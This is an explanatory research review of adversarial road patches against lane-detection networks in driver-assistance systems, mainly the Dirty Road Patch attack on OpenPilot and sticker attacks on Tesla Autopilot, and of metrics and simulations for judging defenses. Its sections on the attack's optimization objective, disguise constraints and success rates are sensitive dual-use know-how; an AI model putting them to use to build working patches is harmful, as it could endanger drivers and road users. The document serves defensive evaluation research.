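# Adversarial Training and Robustness Benchmarking of Lane Detection Models

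## Lane detectors, lane centering and misleading road patches

A lane detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns the positions of lane lines. Carmakers use lane detectors mainly for automated lane centering (ALC), a driver-assistance function that steers the car to the middle of the detected lane. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo have sold cars with it. ALC is Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the driver must watch the road continuously and step in when the software errs.

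Patterns on the road surface can cause such errors. An ordinary shadow, reflection or tire mark can resemble a lane line or hide one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these patterns environmental illusions. Since 2019, security researchers have also misled lane detectors deliberately, using stickers on the ground and large computer-optimized patterns. Other researchers try to make detectors more robust. Some use adversarial training, which means training the network on images altered to raise its current error, and others clean up the camera image before detection. Benchmarks compare detectors on the same disturbed roads.

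### From camera image to steering

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, is a convenient example because its code is public. Owners install it by mounting a dashcam-like device in a supported car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the December 2019 version used images to control the car's movement.

The software crops the camera frame to the stretch of road ahead. The network receives this crop, 512 by 256 pixels, together with 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame, which steady the output because lane lines change little between frames. The network returns three curves: the left line, the right line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points spaced one meter apart. The software fits a cubic polynomial to each curve and blends them, weighted by confidence, into one desired driving path. It repeats these steps 20 times a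 second.

A controller then searches numerically for the steering angle that will keep the car close to the desired path, given its speed and current steering angle. The last step sends steering commands 100 times a second, each of which can change the angle by at most 0.25°. It sends five commands between camera frames, so a single image can change the steering angle by at most 1.25°, however wrong the detected lane is. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimeters.

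One misread frame is therefore harmless. An attack has to make the network misread many frames in a row, and each one turns the car slightly, which changes what the camera records next.

More recent versions of OpenPilot do not divide the work this way. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied version 0.9.7, in which neural networks plan the car's path directly from the images. They still treat road patches as a threat to this version, but they simulated a patch's effect by altering the network's output, so they did not test whether a real patch would mislead the newer network.

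### What the network returns

Zhang and colleagues define a lane detector as a function $f_\theta$ from an image $I$ to a set of lane positions. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$, the network's internal weights, that make the average error small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,\,y)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(I),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ stands for the true lane positions and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction lies from them.

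The definition doesn't specify what form the positions take. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a controller can compute the middle of the lane only if it gets each line separately, as an ordered set of points or as the equation of a curve. Five designs produce this output in different ways.

- Segmentation models label every pixel as lane line or background. Further software has to sort the labeled pixels into individual lines and fit curves to them. The design is slow, because most of the computation goes into background, but all three top entries in the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, a public contest, used it.
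- Row-wise classification models lay a coarse grid over the image and pick, for each lane line, the one cell in every row that most likely contains it. They are fast: Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, cite more than 300 frames per second for one of them, against 75 for a segmentation model. They cope badly with a line that runs nearly sideways across the image, since several cells in a row then belong to it.
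- Curve-fitting models output the coefficients of a curve, for instance the four numbers in $x = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d$. They need little computing power but are generally less accurate, and they lean toward straight lines because most lines in the training data are straight. Sato and Chen put OpenPilot in this group, although the 2019 version returned points and fitted the cubic afterwards.
- Anchor-based models start from a large set of preset straight lines, called anchors. The network scores each anchor and predicts how far to shift it sideways at a series of fixed heights in the image.
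- Keypoint models find scattered points that lie on lane lines and then group the points into lines, for example by predicting each point's offset from the start of its line. This skips most of the background and yields points that a planner can use directly.

A network's design limits the errors it can produce. A network that outputs a cubic can produce a lane that changes direction at most twice, whereas one that labels pixels can produce any shape.

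### Adversarial examples, on screen and on asphalt

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error, whereas training holds the images fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and can calculate the adjustment from the gradient, which gives the change in error when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trying many variants of the image.

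The classic adversarial example is digital noise spread across the whole image, too faint for a person to notice. To use it against a car, an attacker would have to break into the car's software and alter the live camera feed, which Chen and colleagues list as a separate type of attack. A road patch (a printed or painted pattern on the road surface, optimized to make a lane detector misplace lane lines) needs no break-in, but it has to work under much tighter restrictions. It can change only the part of the image it covers. Printing and lighting alter its shades, and its apparent size and angle change from frame to frame as the car approaches. A pattern that works under these conditions is usually visible, so the attacker makes it look like something that belongs on a road. Defenses that remove faint noise may do little against such a patch.

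Misleading a network also does not always affect how the car drives. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### The Dirty Road Patch attack

The reference threat for lane detectors is the Dirty Road Patch (DRP) attack, which Sato and colleagues published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021. It disguises an optimized road patch as a stained repair. It aims to move the car out of its lane before an attentive driver can react, which the group defined as 0.735 meters of sideways movement on a highway, or 0.285 meters on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. The attack is white-box and assumes that the attacker owns a copy of the same automated lane centering (ALC)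 system, knows its internal workings, and has a camera recording of a drive along the target road.

To keep the patch disguised, the attacker may only brighten an asphalt-colored base along the gray scale, as dust or white stains would, and every stain must be darker than the painted lane lines. In the main tests, the attacker could change at most half of the patch's pixels. Where the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line exactly as it was. The detector therefore misplaces the lane lines even though the correct ones remain in both the driver's view and the network's input.

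Steering angle would be the natural thing to optimize, but it is out of reach. The controller finds the angle by numerical search, and an attacker generally cannot differentiate through that search back to the pixels of the image. Sato and colleagues therefore aim one step earlier, at the desired driving path. A working controller follows this path, so bending the path amounts to turning the wheel. If $\rho_t(d)$ is the sideways position of the path at distance $d$ ahead of the car in frame $t$, the main term of their objective is the sum of its slopes:

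$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d} \rho_t'(d)$$

Raising the sum bends the path left, and lowering it bends the path right. A second term penalizes bright stains. The polynomial fit is differentiable, unlike the controller, so gradients flow from the path's slope back through the lane points and the network to the patch.

Because steering commands are limited, the patch has to work over many frames. Later frames depend on how far the car has turned in earlier ones, so the optimizer needs images of a drive that never took place. Sato and colleagues simulate the car's motion with a simple vehicle model and warp the recorded images to match. This seems to account for much of the attack's strength. For comparison, they optimized a patch with the same objective but for random shifts and rotations within a single frame. At a length of 36 meters, it succeeded in 50% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the DRP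 attack. At 12 meters, it succeeded in none, compared with 66% for the DRP attack.

The main tests used comma2k19, a public collection of more than 33 hours of human driving between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues picked 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right. They ran the resulting 80 scenarios at three levels of stain brightness.

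| Stains | Success rate | Mean time to success |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| Medium | 100% | 0.887 s |
| Brightest | 100% | 0.886 s |

The times are averages over successful trials only, and are little more than a third of the 2.5 seconds that the group allows for a driver to react. Knowing the exact network helps an attacker but is not essential. Patches made for one of three OpenPilot lane detectors also worked on the other two in 63% of cases on average.

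These figures come from recorded video, with the patch inserted digitally and the car's trajectory simulated. The group also ran simulator and vehicle tests, but never drove a car over a full-size printed patch.

The driver may not be much of a safeguard either. In a survey, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people with driving experience pictures of the road ahead. At 2.5 seconds before the attack would succeed, fewer than 15% said they would take over on seeing either of the two fainter patches, about the same share as for a clean repair. This is only weak evidence about behavior at the wheel, because the respondents were looking at pictures rather than driving.

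### The earlier Tesla stickers

Two years before the DRP attack appeared at USENIX, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described how stickers on the road made a Tesla enter the oncoming lane. The stickers lay on a stretch without lane lines, and Autopilot followed them as a lane line. The lab's technical paper, quoted by Boing Boing (2019), attributed the weakness to the system's architecture, which based the driving decision on camera-based lane recognition alone and did not check whether the new lane led into opposing traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes.

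Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, followed up with a black-box attack on a Tesla Model S. They reverse engineered the firmware far enough to feed in altered camera images and read out the detected lane. They then used search algorithms to find markings that a person would hardly notice but that produced a strong false line. Stickers one centimeter wide were enough to produce one. At a crossroads, where the painted lines break off, markings found this way led the car 5.1 meters sideways into the oncoming lane at an average speed above 40 km/h.

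The Tesla experiments have the advantage of using a real car and real stickers. The DRP attack was tested in far more scenarios, and it works on roads with intact lane lines, the setting engineers design ALC for. False lines alone appear to be much less effective on such roads. Sato and colleagues tried solid white lines instead of stains against OpenPilot, testing a dense set of placements within the patch area and keeping the most successful one. TheLines had a success rate of 2.5% when they were 12 meters long and 54% at 36 meters.

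Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting detected lines that are implausibly thin or that conflict with the real ones. That might stop their own stickers, but a DRP patch contains no thin false line to reject. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other means of attack: shadows made by blocking sunlight, lane lines projected from drones or shown on digital billboards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants in a model.

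### Three questions for any defense

The useful measure of protection is the drop in the number of attacks that push the car out of its lane, because a better image score may not change where the car goes.

Making a detector resist road patches can worsen its performance in ordinary driving. For example, a detector that always reported a straight lane would resist every patch but fail on curves. Sato and colleagues tried five ways of altering the camera image before detection, and none of them stopped the DRP attack without also harming performance in ordinary driving.

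A defense against road patches should be tested with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimizes the patch again with the defense in place. A patch made for the undefended network is a weak test, because an attacker who knows about the defense would not use that patch. If the defense blurs the image, a white-box attacker can include the blur in the optimization and look for stains that still work after blurring. If the defense is a retrained network, the attacker can compute gradients through the new weights as before.

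## Measuring robustness by image scores and by vehicle deviation

Most published results for lane detectors are image scores, which compare detected lines with hand-marked ones and involve no driving. The two standard scores, accuracy and F1, come from the 2017 TuSimple challenge. Researchers still rely on them, and Zhang and colleagues reported both in 2026 alongside simulator tests in which OpenPilot steers. Whether researchers can use these scores to judge a defense depends on how closely the scores track driving performance.

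### Accuracy, F1 and overlap

TuSimple's test set has 2,782 one-second clips of 20 frames each, and only the last frame of each clip has marked lane lines. A marked line is a list of points at fixed image heights $H$. A detected point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels, measured sideways, of the marked point at the same height. The accuracy of a line is the share of heights at which the detector is correct:

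$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \mathrm{tp}_i$$

Here $\mathrm{tp}_i$ is 1 if the point at height $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Sato and Chen (2021) point out in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* that heights where the detector correctly reports no line, such as those in the sky, also count as correct. Even a useless detection can therefore score above zero.

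F1 works on whole lines. A detected line is a hit if its accuracy exceeds 85%. Precision $P$ is the share of detected lines that are hits, recall $R$ is the share of marked lines that the detector found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that finds both lines of a lane and adds a false third one has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

CULane, another widely used dataset, uses an overlap measure instead. The scoring software draws the detected and marked lines as 30-pixel-wide strips and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. For two vertical strips $s$ pixels apart, the result is $(30-s)/(30+s)$. A 10-pixel shift gives 0.5, the usual cutoff for a hit, and a 20-pixel shift gives 0.2. This cutoff is stricter than TuSimple's limit, but the measure still depends on sideways distance in pixels, and Sato and Chen consider the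 two measures almost equivalent.

### Where pixels and steering diverge

In a hypothetical example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.2 meters above a flat road. The detector places the left line 25 pixels too far left and the right line 25 pixels too far right. Every point on both lines is outside the 20-pixel limit, so accuracy is zero wherever there is a line to find, and F1 is also zero. But the midpoint between the lines is correct, so the car steers as if the detection were perfect.

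If both lines shift 25 pixels to the same side, the score is again zero and the lane keeps its shape in the image, but this time the car responds. A pixel covers more road at greater distances, so 25 pixels correspond to 25 centimeters at 10 meters and one meter at 40. The detected lane therefore points about 1.4° to one side. A controller that steers toward a point 20 meters ahead would settle about half a meter off center and then continue parallel to the lane.

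A line that bends only far ahead gets a much better score. Suppose the scoring uses 31 heights, 10 pixels apart, starting 20 pixels below the horizon. With this camera, the top four heights correspond to road 60, 40, 30 and 24 meters ahead, and the other 27 cover the road from 20 meters down to less than 4. A detected line that is right up to 20 meters and then swings into the next lane is correct at 27 of 31 heights. Its accuracy is 87%, so it counts as a hit in the F1 score. At 65 mph, the car covers 20 meters in 0.7 seconds. A controller that plans more than 20 meters ahead will start to turn, and it will keep turning if the next frames show the same bend.

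The scores also weight all lane lines equally. Missing the far line of the neighboring lane lowers accuracy as much as missing the left line of the car's own lane. The first error doesn't affect lane centering, but after the second, the software may mistake the neighboring lane's line for the missing one and steer the car left. Sato and Chen therefore scored only the two lines of the car's own lane. With this scoring, four well-known detectors reached accuracies between 72% and 94% on 30 TuSimple clips, compared with 89% to 97% in the papers that introduced them.

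Finally, an average over images doesn't show how the errors are spread over time. A car still steers normally if its detector misreads one isolated frame in every 20, but it may leave its lane if the same number of errors fall within one second of driving. The average score is the same in both cases.

### Deviation in a simulated drive

In their 2022 paper, Sato and Chen proposed two measures based on where the car goes. End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD) is the largest distance from the lane center that the car reaches during a short simulated drive:

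$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

$L_t$ is the car's sideways position at frame $t$, $C_t$ is the position of the lane center beside it, and $T_E$ is the length of the drive. The calculation is a closed loop, meaning that the detector's output changes the next image it receives:

1. The detector finds the lane lines in the current frame.
2. OpenPilot's controller takes the middle between them as the desired path and computes a steering angle, within the usual limits on steering changes.
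3. As in the DRP study, a motion model moves the car and the software warps the recorded video to match, which yields the next frame.

Sato and Chen ran this loop for 20 frames, or one second, since the DRP attack needs a little less than that on average.

The loop is too slow to run throughout a detector's training, because each image depends on the ones before it. Per-Frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD) gets by with one image. The detector processes that image, and the controller and motion model move the car by one frame. From then on, the controller receives the true lane center instead of detections, and the car tries to get back to it. PSLD is the largest distance from the center on the way, divided by the number of simulated frames $T_p$:

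$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p} \max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde{L}_t - C_t|$$

The tilde marks positions from this shortened simulation. In effect, PSLD measures how far the car drifts after one misread image if no further errors follow. Sato and Chen used 10 frames for their main results.

### How well the scores track driving

Comparing image scores with deviation requires footage with both marked lane lines and driving data. Sato and Chen found no such dataset, so they built Comma2k19-LD by marking the lane lines in 100 one-second clips of driving above 30 mph, 2,000 frames in all. They tested four detectors on each clip without an attack and with a 36-meter DRP-style patch, which pushed the car left in half of the clips and right in the others. The detectors, all trained on TuSimple, represent four of the designs described earlier: segmentation (SCNN), row-wise classification (UltraFast),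 curve fitting (PolyLaneNet) and anchors (LaneATT).

The table shows how strongly each score correlates with E2E-LD across clips. A coefficient of 1 means the two rise together linearly, −1 means one falls linearly as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Detector | Accuracy, benign | F1, benign | PSLD, benign | Accuracy, attacked | F1, attacked | PSLD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
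| SCNN | −0.65 | −0.60 | 0.93 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.54 | −0.24 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.28 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | −0.58 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

Sato and Chen interpret the negative benign coefficients as a conflict between image scores and driving. They conclude that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse, and they repeat this on the project page.

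This reading seems to have the sign backwards. A larger E2E-LD means worse driving, so if accurate detection keeps a car near the lane center, accuracy and E2E-LD should correlate negatively, as they do in ordinary driving. A positive correlation would have been the worrying result. The paper's conclusion would follow only if Sato and Chen had reversed E2E-LD before correlating, so that larger values meant better driving. That is very unlikely, because the appendix also tests two simple measures of distance error, for which larger values are clearly worse, and both correlate positively with E2E-LD.

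On ordinary roads, image scores are a fair guide to driving. Accuracy and F1 each account for 30% to 42% of the variation in deviation between clips (the squared correlation coefficients). Under attack, they account for at most 8%. Sato and Chen call the attacked correlations statistically insignificant, although they mark three of the eight as significant in their table, all negative. After the correction, there is still a case against judging defenses by image scores, but only the attacked clips support it.

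The sign problem also affected a search for better thresholds. Sato and Chen tried pixel limits from 5 to 50 and hit thresholds from 50% to 90%, and listed the pair with the highest coefficient for F1 as "best". For benign clips, that pair was 5 pixels and 90%, where the coefficients lie between −0.24 and 0.10. If negative coefficients are the desirable ones, this is one of the least informative settings.

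Unfamiliar footage does not explain the results. When Sato and Chen trained the detectors further on 100 other comma2k19 clips, the benign coefficients stayed negative, between −0.26 and −0.65, and none of the coefficients under attack was significant. Each coefficient compares clips for a single detector, so it does not show whether a detector with a better average score also drives better than its rivals. The study has only four detectors to compare on that question, and under attack the two kinds of measure rank them differently.

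PSLD looks far superior under attack, but part of its advantage probably comes from how it is computed. For an attacked frame, Sato and Chen first simulate the attacked drive up to the previous frame. If the patch has already pushed the car half a meter off center, PSLD starts from there and largely reproduces the deviation it is supposed to predict. It also loses its speed advantage, since the slow simulation has to run first. The benign coefficients, from 0.38 to 0.93, are a fairer test because there PSLD starts from the human driver's path. The absolute values also need caution, because the average PSLD under attack, 0.42 to 0.80 meters, is higher than the average E2E-LD of 0.38 to 0.72 meters, which seems inconsistent with a division by 10. A constant factor would not change the correlations, though.

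A simpler alternative is to measure the average distance in meters between detected and true lines on the road. Its coefficients average 0.41 in ordinary driving and 0.29 under attack, compared with 0.59 and 0.95 for PSLD. According to Sato and Chen, distant points dominate this average because detectors misplace them most, yet they matter least for steering. The line in the example that bends far ahead can therefore turn the car, but the same bend close to the car would turn it more.

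### When a deviation counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate requires a limit beyond which the car has gone too far. Sato and colleagues derive theirs from the free space beside the car. A car of width $C$ in the middle of a lane of width $L$ has $(L-C)/2$ on each side. Their reference car, the Toyota RAV4 that recorded the comma2k19 drives, is 2.13 meters wide including its mirrors. With American design widths of 3.6 meters for a highway lane and 2.7 meters for a local one, this gives

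$$\frac{3.6 - 2.13}{2} = 0.735 \text{ m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.7 - 2.13}{2} = 0.285 \text{ m}$$

At that point the car's mirror is above the lane line. Most of the car is still in its lane, and whether it hits anything depends on what is next to it. The local limit also depends on the choice of car. A car 20 centimeters narrower has 0.385 meters on each side, a third more.

The time limit of 2.5 seconds comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidelines and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues used the lowest figure to avoid overstating the attack's success. All these figures describe drivers braking in ordinary traffic. Sato and colleagues argue that someone supervising lane centering is as passive about steering as a normal driver is about braking,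 and probably reacts more slowly. In a simulator study they cite, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

The exact time limit hardly matters for the undefended OpenPilot, since the DRP attack succeeds long before it, but it can matter a great deal for a defense. If a defense delays the same deviation to 2.6 seconds, every attack counts as a failure, even though a driver who reacts slowly would still end up over the line. Success times are therefore worth reporting alongside success rates.

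E2E-LD doesn't translate directly into attack success. Its drives lasted one second, so we can't tell from an average of 0.5 meters where the car would have been at 2.5 seconds. It also measures deviation from the lane center, while Sato and colleagues measure it from the path the car takes without the patch.

A smaller choice is whether to take the direction of the deviation into account. Sato and Chen (2021) report both a targeted rate, for cars that move to the side the attacker chose, and an untargeted rate, for cars that move too far to either side. For one detector under the white-box DRP attack, the targeted rate is 78% and the untargeted rate is 98%.

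### Failures without an attack

In the 2021 study, Sato and Chen defined the benign failure rate as the share of drives without an attack in which the simulated car ends up more than 0.735 meters from the human driver's path. Across 20 highway recordings, the rate ranged from 5% to 30% (one to six drives) for the four detectors. Ideally it would be zero, but a failure isn't necessarily caused by the detector. The motion model is imprecise, and because human drivers don't always keep to the middle of the lane, a simulated car that centers itself perfectly can fail by this definition.

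In their tests of defenses, Sato and colleagues use a benign-case success rate, the share of attack-free scenarios in which the car stays in its lane with the defense switched on. This rate shows how much a defense harms normal driving, provided that the undefended system drives the same scenarios without trouble. It is not the inverse of the benign failure rate, which shows how well the car drives in the simulation with a given detector.

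Measuring an attack's effect against the car's own unattacked path keeps ordinary drift out of the success rate. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that also process language, does this in closed-loop tests by subtracting the deviation of the benign run. It counts an attack as successful only if the average excess deviation stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps, which filters out brief jolts.

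The subtraction can let a poor defense lower the attack success rate. Suppose a defended detector already holds the car 0.5 meters left of center on a highway before any attack. Another 0.235 meters would bring the mirror to the line, but the attack doesn't count as successful until it has added 0.735 meters. The problem would show up only in the car's distance from the lane center.

### Adding the consequences

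Half a meter of deviation is harmless on a wide motorway but puts the car over the line on a narrow local road. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) object in *LSM* that measuring deviation in meters leaves out this context. Their Lane Safety Metric rates each detection from 0 (high risk of a fatality) to 1 (safe) without simulating a drive.

It checks first whether the detector sees far enough ahead for an emergency stop, with a 10% margin:

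$$d_{\text{long}} = 1.1\left(v_0\, t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v_0^2}{2a}\right)$$

Here $v_0$ is the car's speed, $t_{\text{delay}}$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the braking deceleration. If the shorter of the two detected lines does not reach that far, the score depends on how fast the car would still be going where the line ends.

The sideways check compares the middle of the detected lane with the true middle. The tolerance is $(L-C)/2$, plus or minus an offset for cars that are not meant to drive in the center. As the error grows from zero to 80% of the tolerance, the score falls linearly from 1 to 0.8. If the error exceeds 80% and persists over the distance the car covers during $t_{\text{delay}}$, the score is instead between 0 and 0.8, depending on the likely impact speed and on whether the neighboring strip carries traffic in the same direction, oncoming traffic, or pedestrians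 and cyclists. The final score is the lower of the forward and sideways scores. A detector that finds only one of the two lines gets 0.

Constructed cases show how much the safety score can differ from image scores. In one, the car is traveling at 100 km/h, with one line detected for 30 meters and the other for 60. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, but the safety score is 0 because even under emergency braking the car would still be moving at almost 18 m/s at the end of the shorter line. In another case, similar to the first pixel example above, both lines are detected in the wrong positions but their midpoint is nearly right. Precision and recall are close to zero, while the safety score is 0.95.

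Gamerdinger and colleagues also ran two real detectors through ten simulated scenarios, none of which included an attack. On one motorway, UltraFast had an F1 of 0.59 and a mean safety score of 0.93. On one rural road, LaneATT had almost the same F1, 0.56, but a safety score of 0.13. Part of the contrast comes from the study's version of F1, which counts a point as correct only if it lies within 10 centimeters of the true line. UltraFast was off by about 30 centimeters on the motorways, so most of its points were counted as wrong, although a car following them would have stayed well inside its lane.

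*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) combines the lane score with one for detecting cars and pedestrians. It also changes the sideways check to use the average deviation along the whole detected lane. This seems worse than the earlier check for evaluating road patches. If a detection is correct for 30 meters and then 1.5 meters off for the last 10, the average deviation is 0.375 meters. That is below 80% of the 0.735-meter highway tolerance, so the detection passes as safe. Under the 2024 rule, an error of that length would normally trigger the check on what lies beside the lane.

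The combined score can obscure lane errors further. Gamerdinger and colleagues add a bonus when the detected lane leads out of the real one but contains no overlooked vehicle or pedestrian, reasoning that there is nothing to hit. A successful patch on an empty test road could earn that bonus, so anyone using this metric to test a defense should report the lane score separately.

Attempts to score detected lanes by how useful they are for driving go back at least to the KITTI road benchmark. Its behavior-based test, described in cvlibs' *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, fits a vehicle-width corridor of 2.2 meters into the detected lane and evaluates it at 20, 30 and 40 meters. Like the two safety metrics, the test involves no controller, so it is easy to repeat but cannot capture how small errors add up over successive frames.

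### How much of the result belongs to the detector

Any measure taken from a driven path depends on the controller, the car, its speed and the road as well as the detector. Sato and Chen expect the choice of controller and motion model to have only minor effects, because lane centering just follows a smooth line. They did not test this with a second controller, and there are reasons to doubt it. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) cites simulation work on how tire grip and the camera's look-ahead distance affect the stability of lane following. In the earlier example of two lines shifted to the same side, the same detection error would leave a car 25 centimeters off center if its controller aimed 10 meters ahead and a full meter off if it aimed 40 meters ahead, and only the larger offset exceeds the highway limit.

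Speed matters even more. In the motion model that Sato and Chen use, a small steering angle $\delta$ held for a time $t$ moves a car with wheelbase $\ell$ sideways by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{v^2\, \delta\, t^2}{2\ell}$$

The same steering error carries the car about twice as far off course in one second at 65 mph as at 45 mph. Road shape also matters, because a detector biased toward straight lines does better on a test set of mostly straight highways.

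A deviation of 0.4 meters therefore depends on the controller and the speed as well as the detector, so differences in deviation are more informative than single values. If the same detector drives the same clips with the same controller, once with a defense and once without, any systematic change in deviation is due to the defense. This comparison can show that a defense works in one setup. Finding out whether it also works in another car would require repeating the comparison with another controller and at other speeds.

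Image scores cannot fill this gap, but they can help explain a result. If a defense restores accuracy and the car still drifts, the remaining errors are probably in the few places that matter for steering, or the controller is amplifying them. This diagnosis needs a system that outputs lane lines. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks on two driving models that compute a driving path from sensor data without a separate lane detector. It reports the car's distance from the lane center at every frame, which can be measured without detected lines.

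## Testing on recorded video, in simulators and with physical vehicles

To measure a defense's effect, researchers need a drive in which a detector's errors can add up over many frames. They have produced such drives in three ways, each of which leaves out something different: warping recorded video, running simulators and, with large simplifications, using real vehicles.

### Why one misread image hardly moves a car

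Because OpenPilot can change its steering angle by at most 1.25° in the 50 milliseconds between images, Sato and colleagues put the effect of one misread image at no more than 0.3 millimeters at 45 mph. The formula for a constant steering angle gives about the same value if the 1.25° refers to the steering wheel. A steering wheel typically turns about 16 times as far as the front wheels, which therefore turn by 0.078°, or 0.00136 radians. For a wheelbase of 2.7 meters and a speed of 20.1 m/s,

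$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2\ell} = \frac{20.1^2 \times 0.00136 \times 0.05^2}{2 \times 2.7} \approx 0.00025 \text{ m}$$

Even this quarter of a millimeter is about three times too large, because the wheel turns gradually and takes the full 50 milliseconds to reach 1.25°.

If the detector misreads every frame, the steering angle can keep growing. With $r$ for the rate at which the front wheels turn, the deviation becomes

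$$y \approx \frac{v^2\, r\, t^3}{6\ell}$$

If misread frames keep a car's steering turning at its maximum rate, the car's sideways deviation grows with the cube of time, so 20 misread frames in a row move it 8,000 times as far as one. At 45 mph, the car moves 8.5 centimeters sideways after half a second and 68 centimeters after a full second. At this steering rate, a car needs at least about 0.80 seconds to reach the deviation limit for highways at 65 mph, and 0.75 seconds to reach the limit for local roads at 45 mph. The DRP attack needed 0.89 seconds on average, so it must have kept the steering close to its maximum rate for most of that time.

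Stopping the attack halfway helps less than the cubic growth of the offset suggests. After ten misread frames the car is only 8.5 centimeters off, but it points about 1.5° to the side and its wheels are still turned. The steering limit also applies when the wheels straighten, which takes another half second, and by then the car is half a meter off. A defense therefore has to work within the first few frames, and a test should continue well after the detector has recovered.

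Each of these small movements changes the next image. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier example, a 1.5° turn to the left shifts everything in the picture about 25 pixels to the right. If the detector locates the lane correctly in this picture, the car will steer back. To keep the car turning, the patch has to cause another detection error, from an angle the car reached only because of earlier errors. Attacks on separate photographs cannot reproduce this feedback.

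### Recorded video with simulated motion

For their 80 main scenarios, Sato and colleagues warped recordings of normal drives to match the simulated car's movements, one frame at a time:

1. Software warps the recorded frame into a bird's-eye view of the road, in which distances in pixels correspond to distances in meters.
2. It draws the patch into this view. The driving log gives the patch's position, so that the patch stays in one place on the road as the car approaches.
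3. A motion model takes the last steering command and computes where the car would now be and which way it would point.
4. The software shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference between this position and the recorded one.
5. It warps the result back to the driver's perspective and crops it to the detector's input.
6. OpenPilot processes the crop and computes the next steering command, which goes into step 3 for the following frame.

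The motion model treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels roll without slipping. In its simplest form, with position $(x, y)$, heading $\beta$, speed $v$ and front-wheel angle $\delta$, it reads

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\beta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\beta, \qquad \dot{\beta} = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\delta$$

If the car moves one meter sideways and turns by 10°, the warped image has gaps where the camera recorded nothing. The gaps are at the edges and leave the detector's crop complete.

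The method's main advantage is that it uses real camera footage of real roads. One recording can also be reused to simulate any number of drives, to the left or right, with or without a defense. But the patch is added digitally, so the test omits the effects of printing, sunlight and the camera lens on it. The warp assumes a flat road, so it distorts anything upright, such as a barrier or another car. The speed is fixed, and other traffic moves as recorded, whatever the simulated car does.

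Sato and colleagues tested how much errors in the motion model affect the attack's success rate. In earlier measurements, the model was off by about 8 centimeters per step when the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The researchers scaled this to 0.8 centimeters for OpenPilot's shorter steps, then added random position errors of up to 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 centimeters at every step. The attack success rate was 97.5% at the first three levels and 95% at the last. In a second test, the car started from 27 positions, some almost at the edge of the lane, and the rate never fell below 88%.

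The result at the highest error level is hard to interpret. The car was typically a meter away from the position the patch was designed for, which is more than either deviation limit, so some cars may have left their lane because of the added errors alone. A control run with the same errors and no patch would show how many, but Sato and colleagues don't report one. The results at lower error levels are more convincing, but even there the errors are random and partly cancel out, whereas a real car that turns less sharply than the model predicts would do so at every step.

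### Rendered roads and simulated physics

A full simulator draws the road itself and calculates how the car's tires and steering respond. Sato and colleagues used LGSVL, an open-source simulator from LG Electronics built on the Unity game engine. They changed OpenPilot to take images from LGSVL instead of the dashcam and send steering commands back. A simple separate controller kept the speed constant. Drawing the frames took too long for real time, so the simulation waited for each one and then ran five steering steps of 10 simulated milliseconds. Slow software therefore has no effect on how the simulated car drives.

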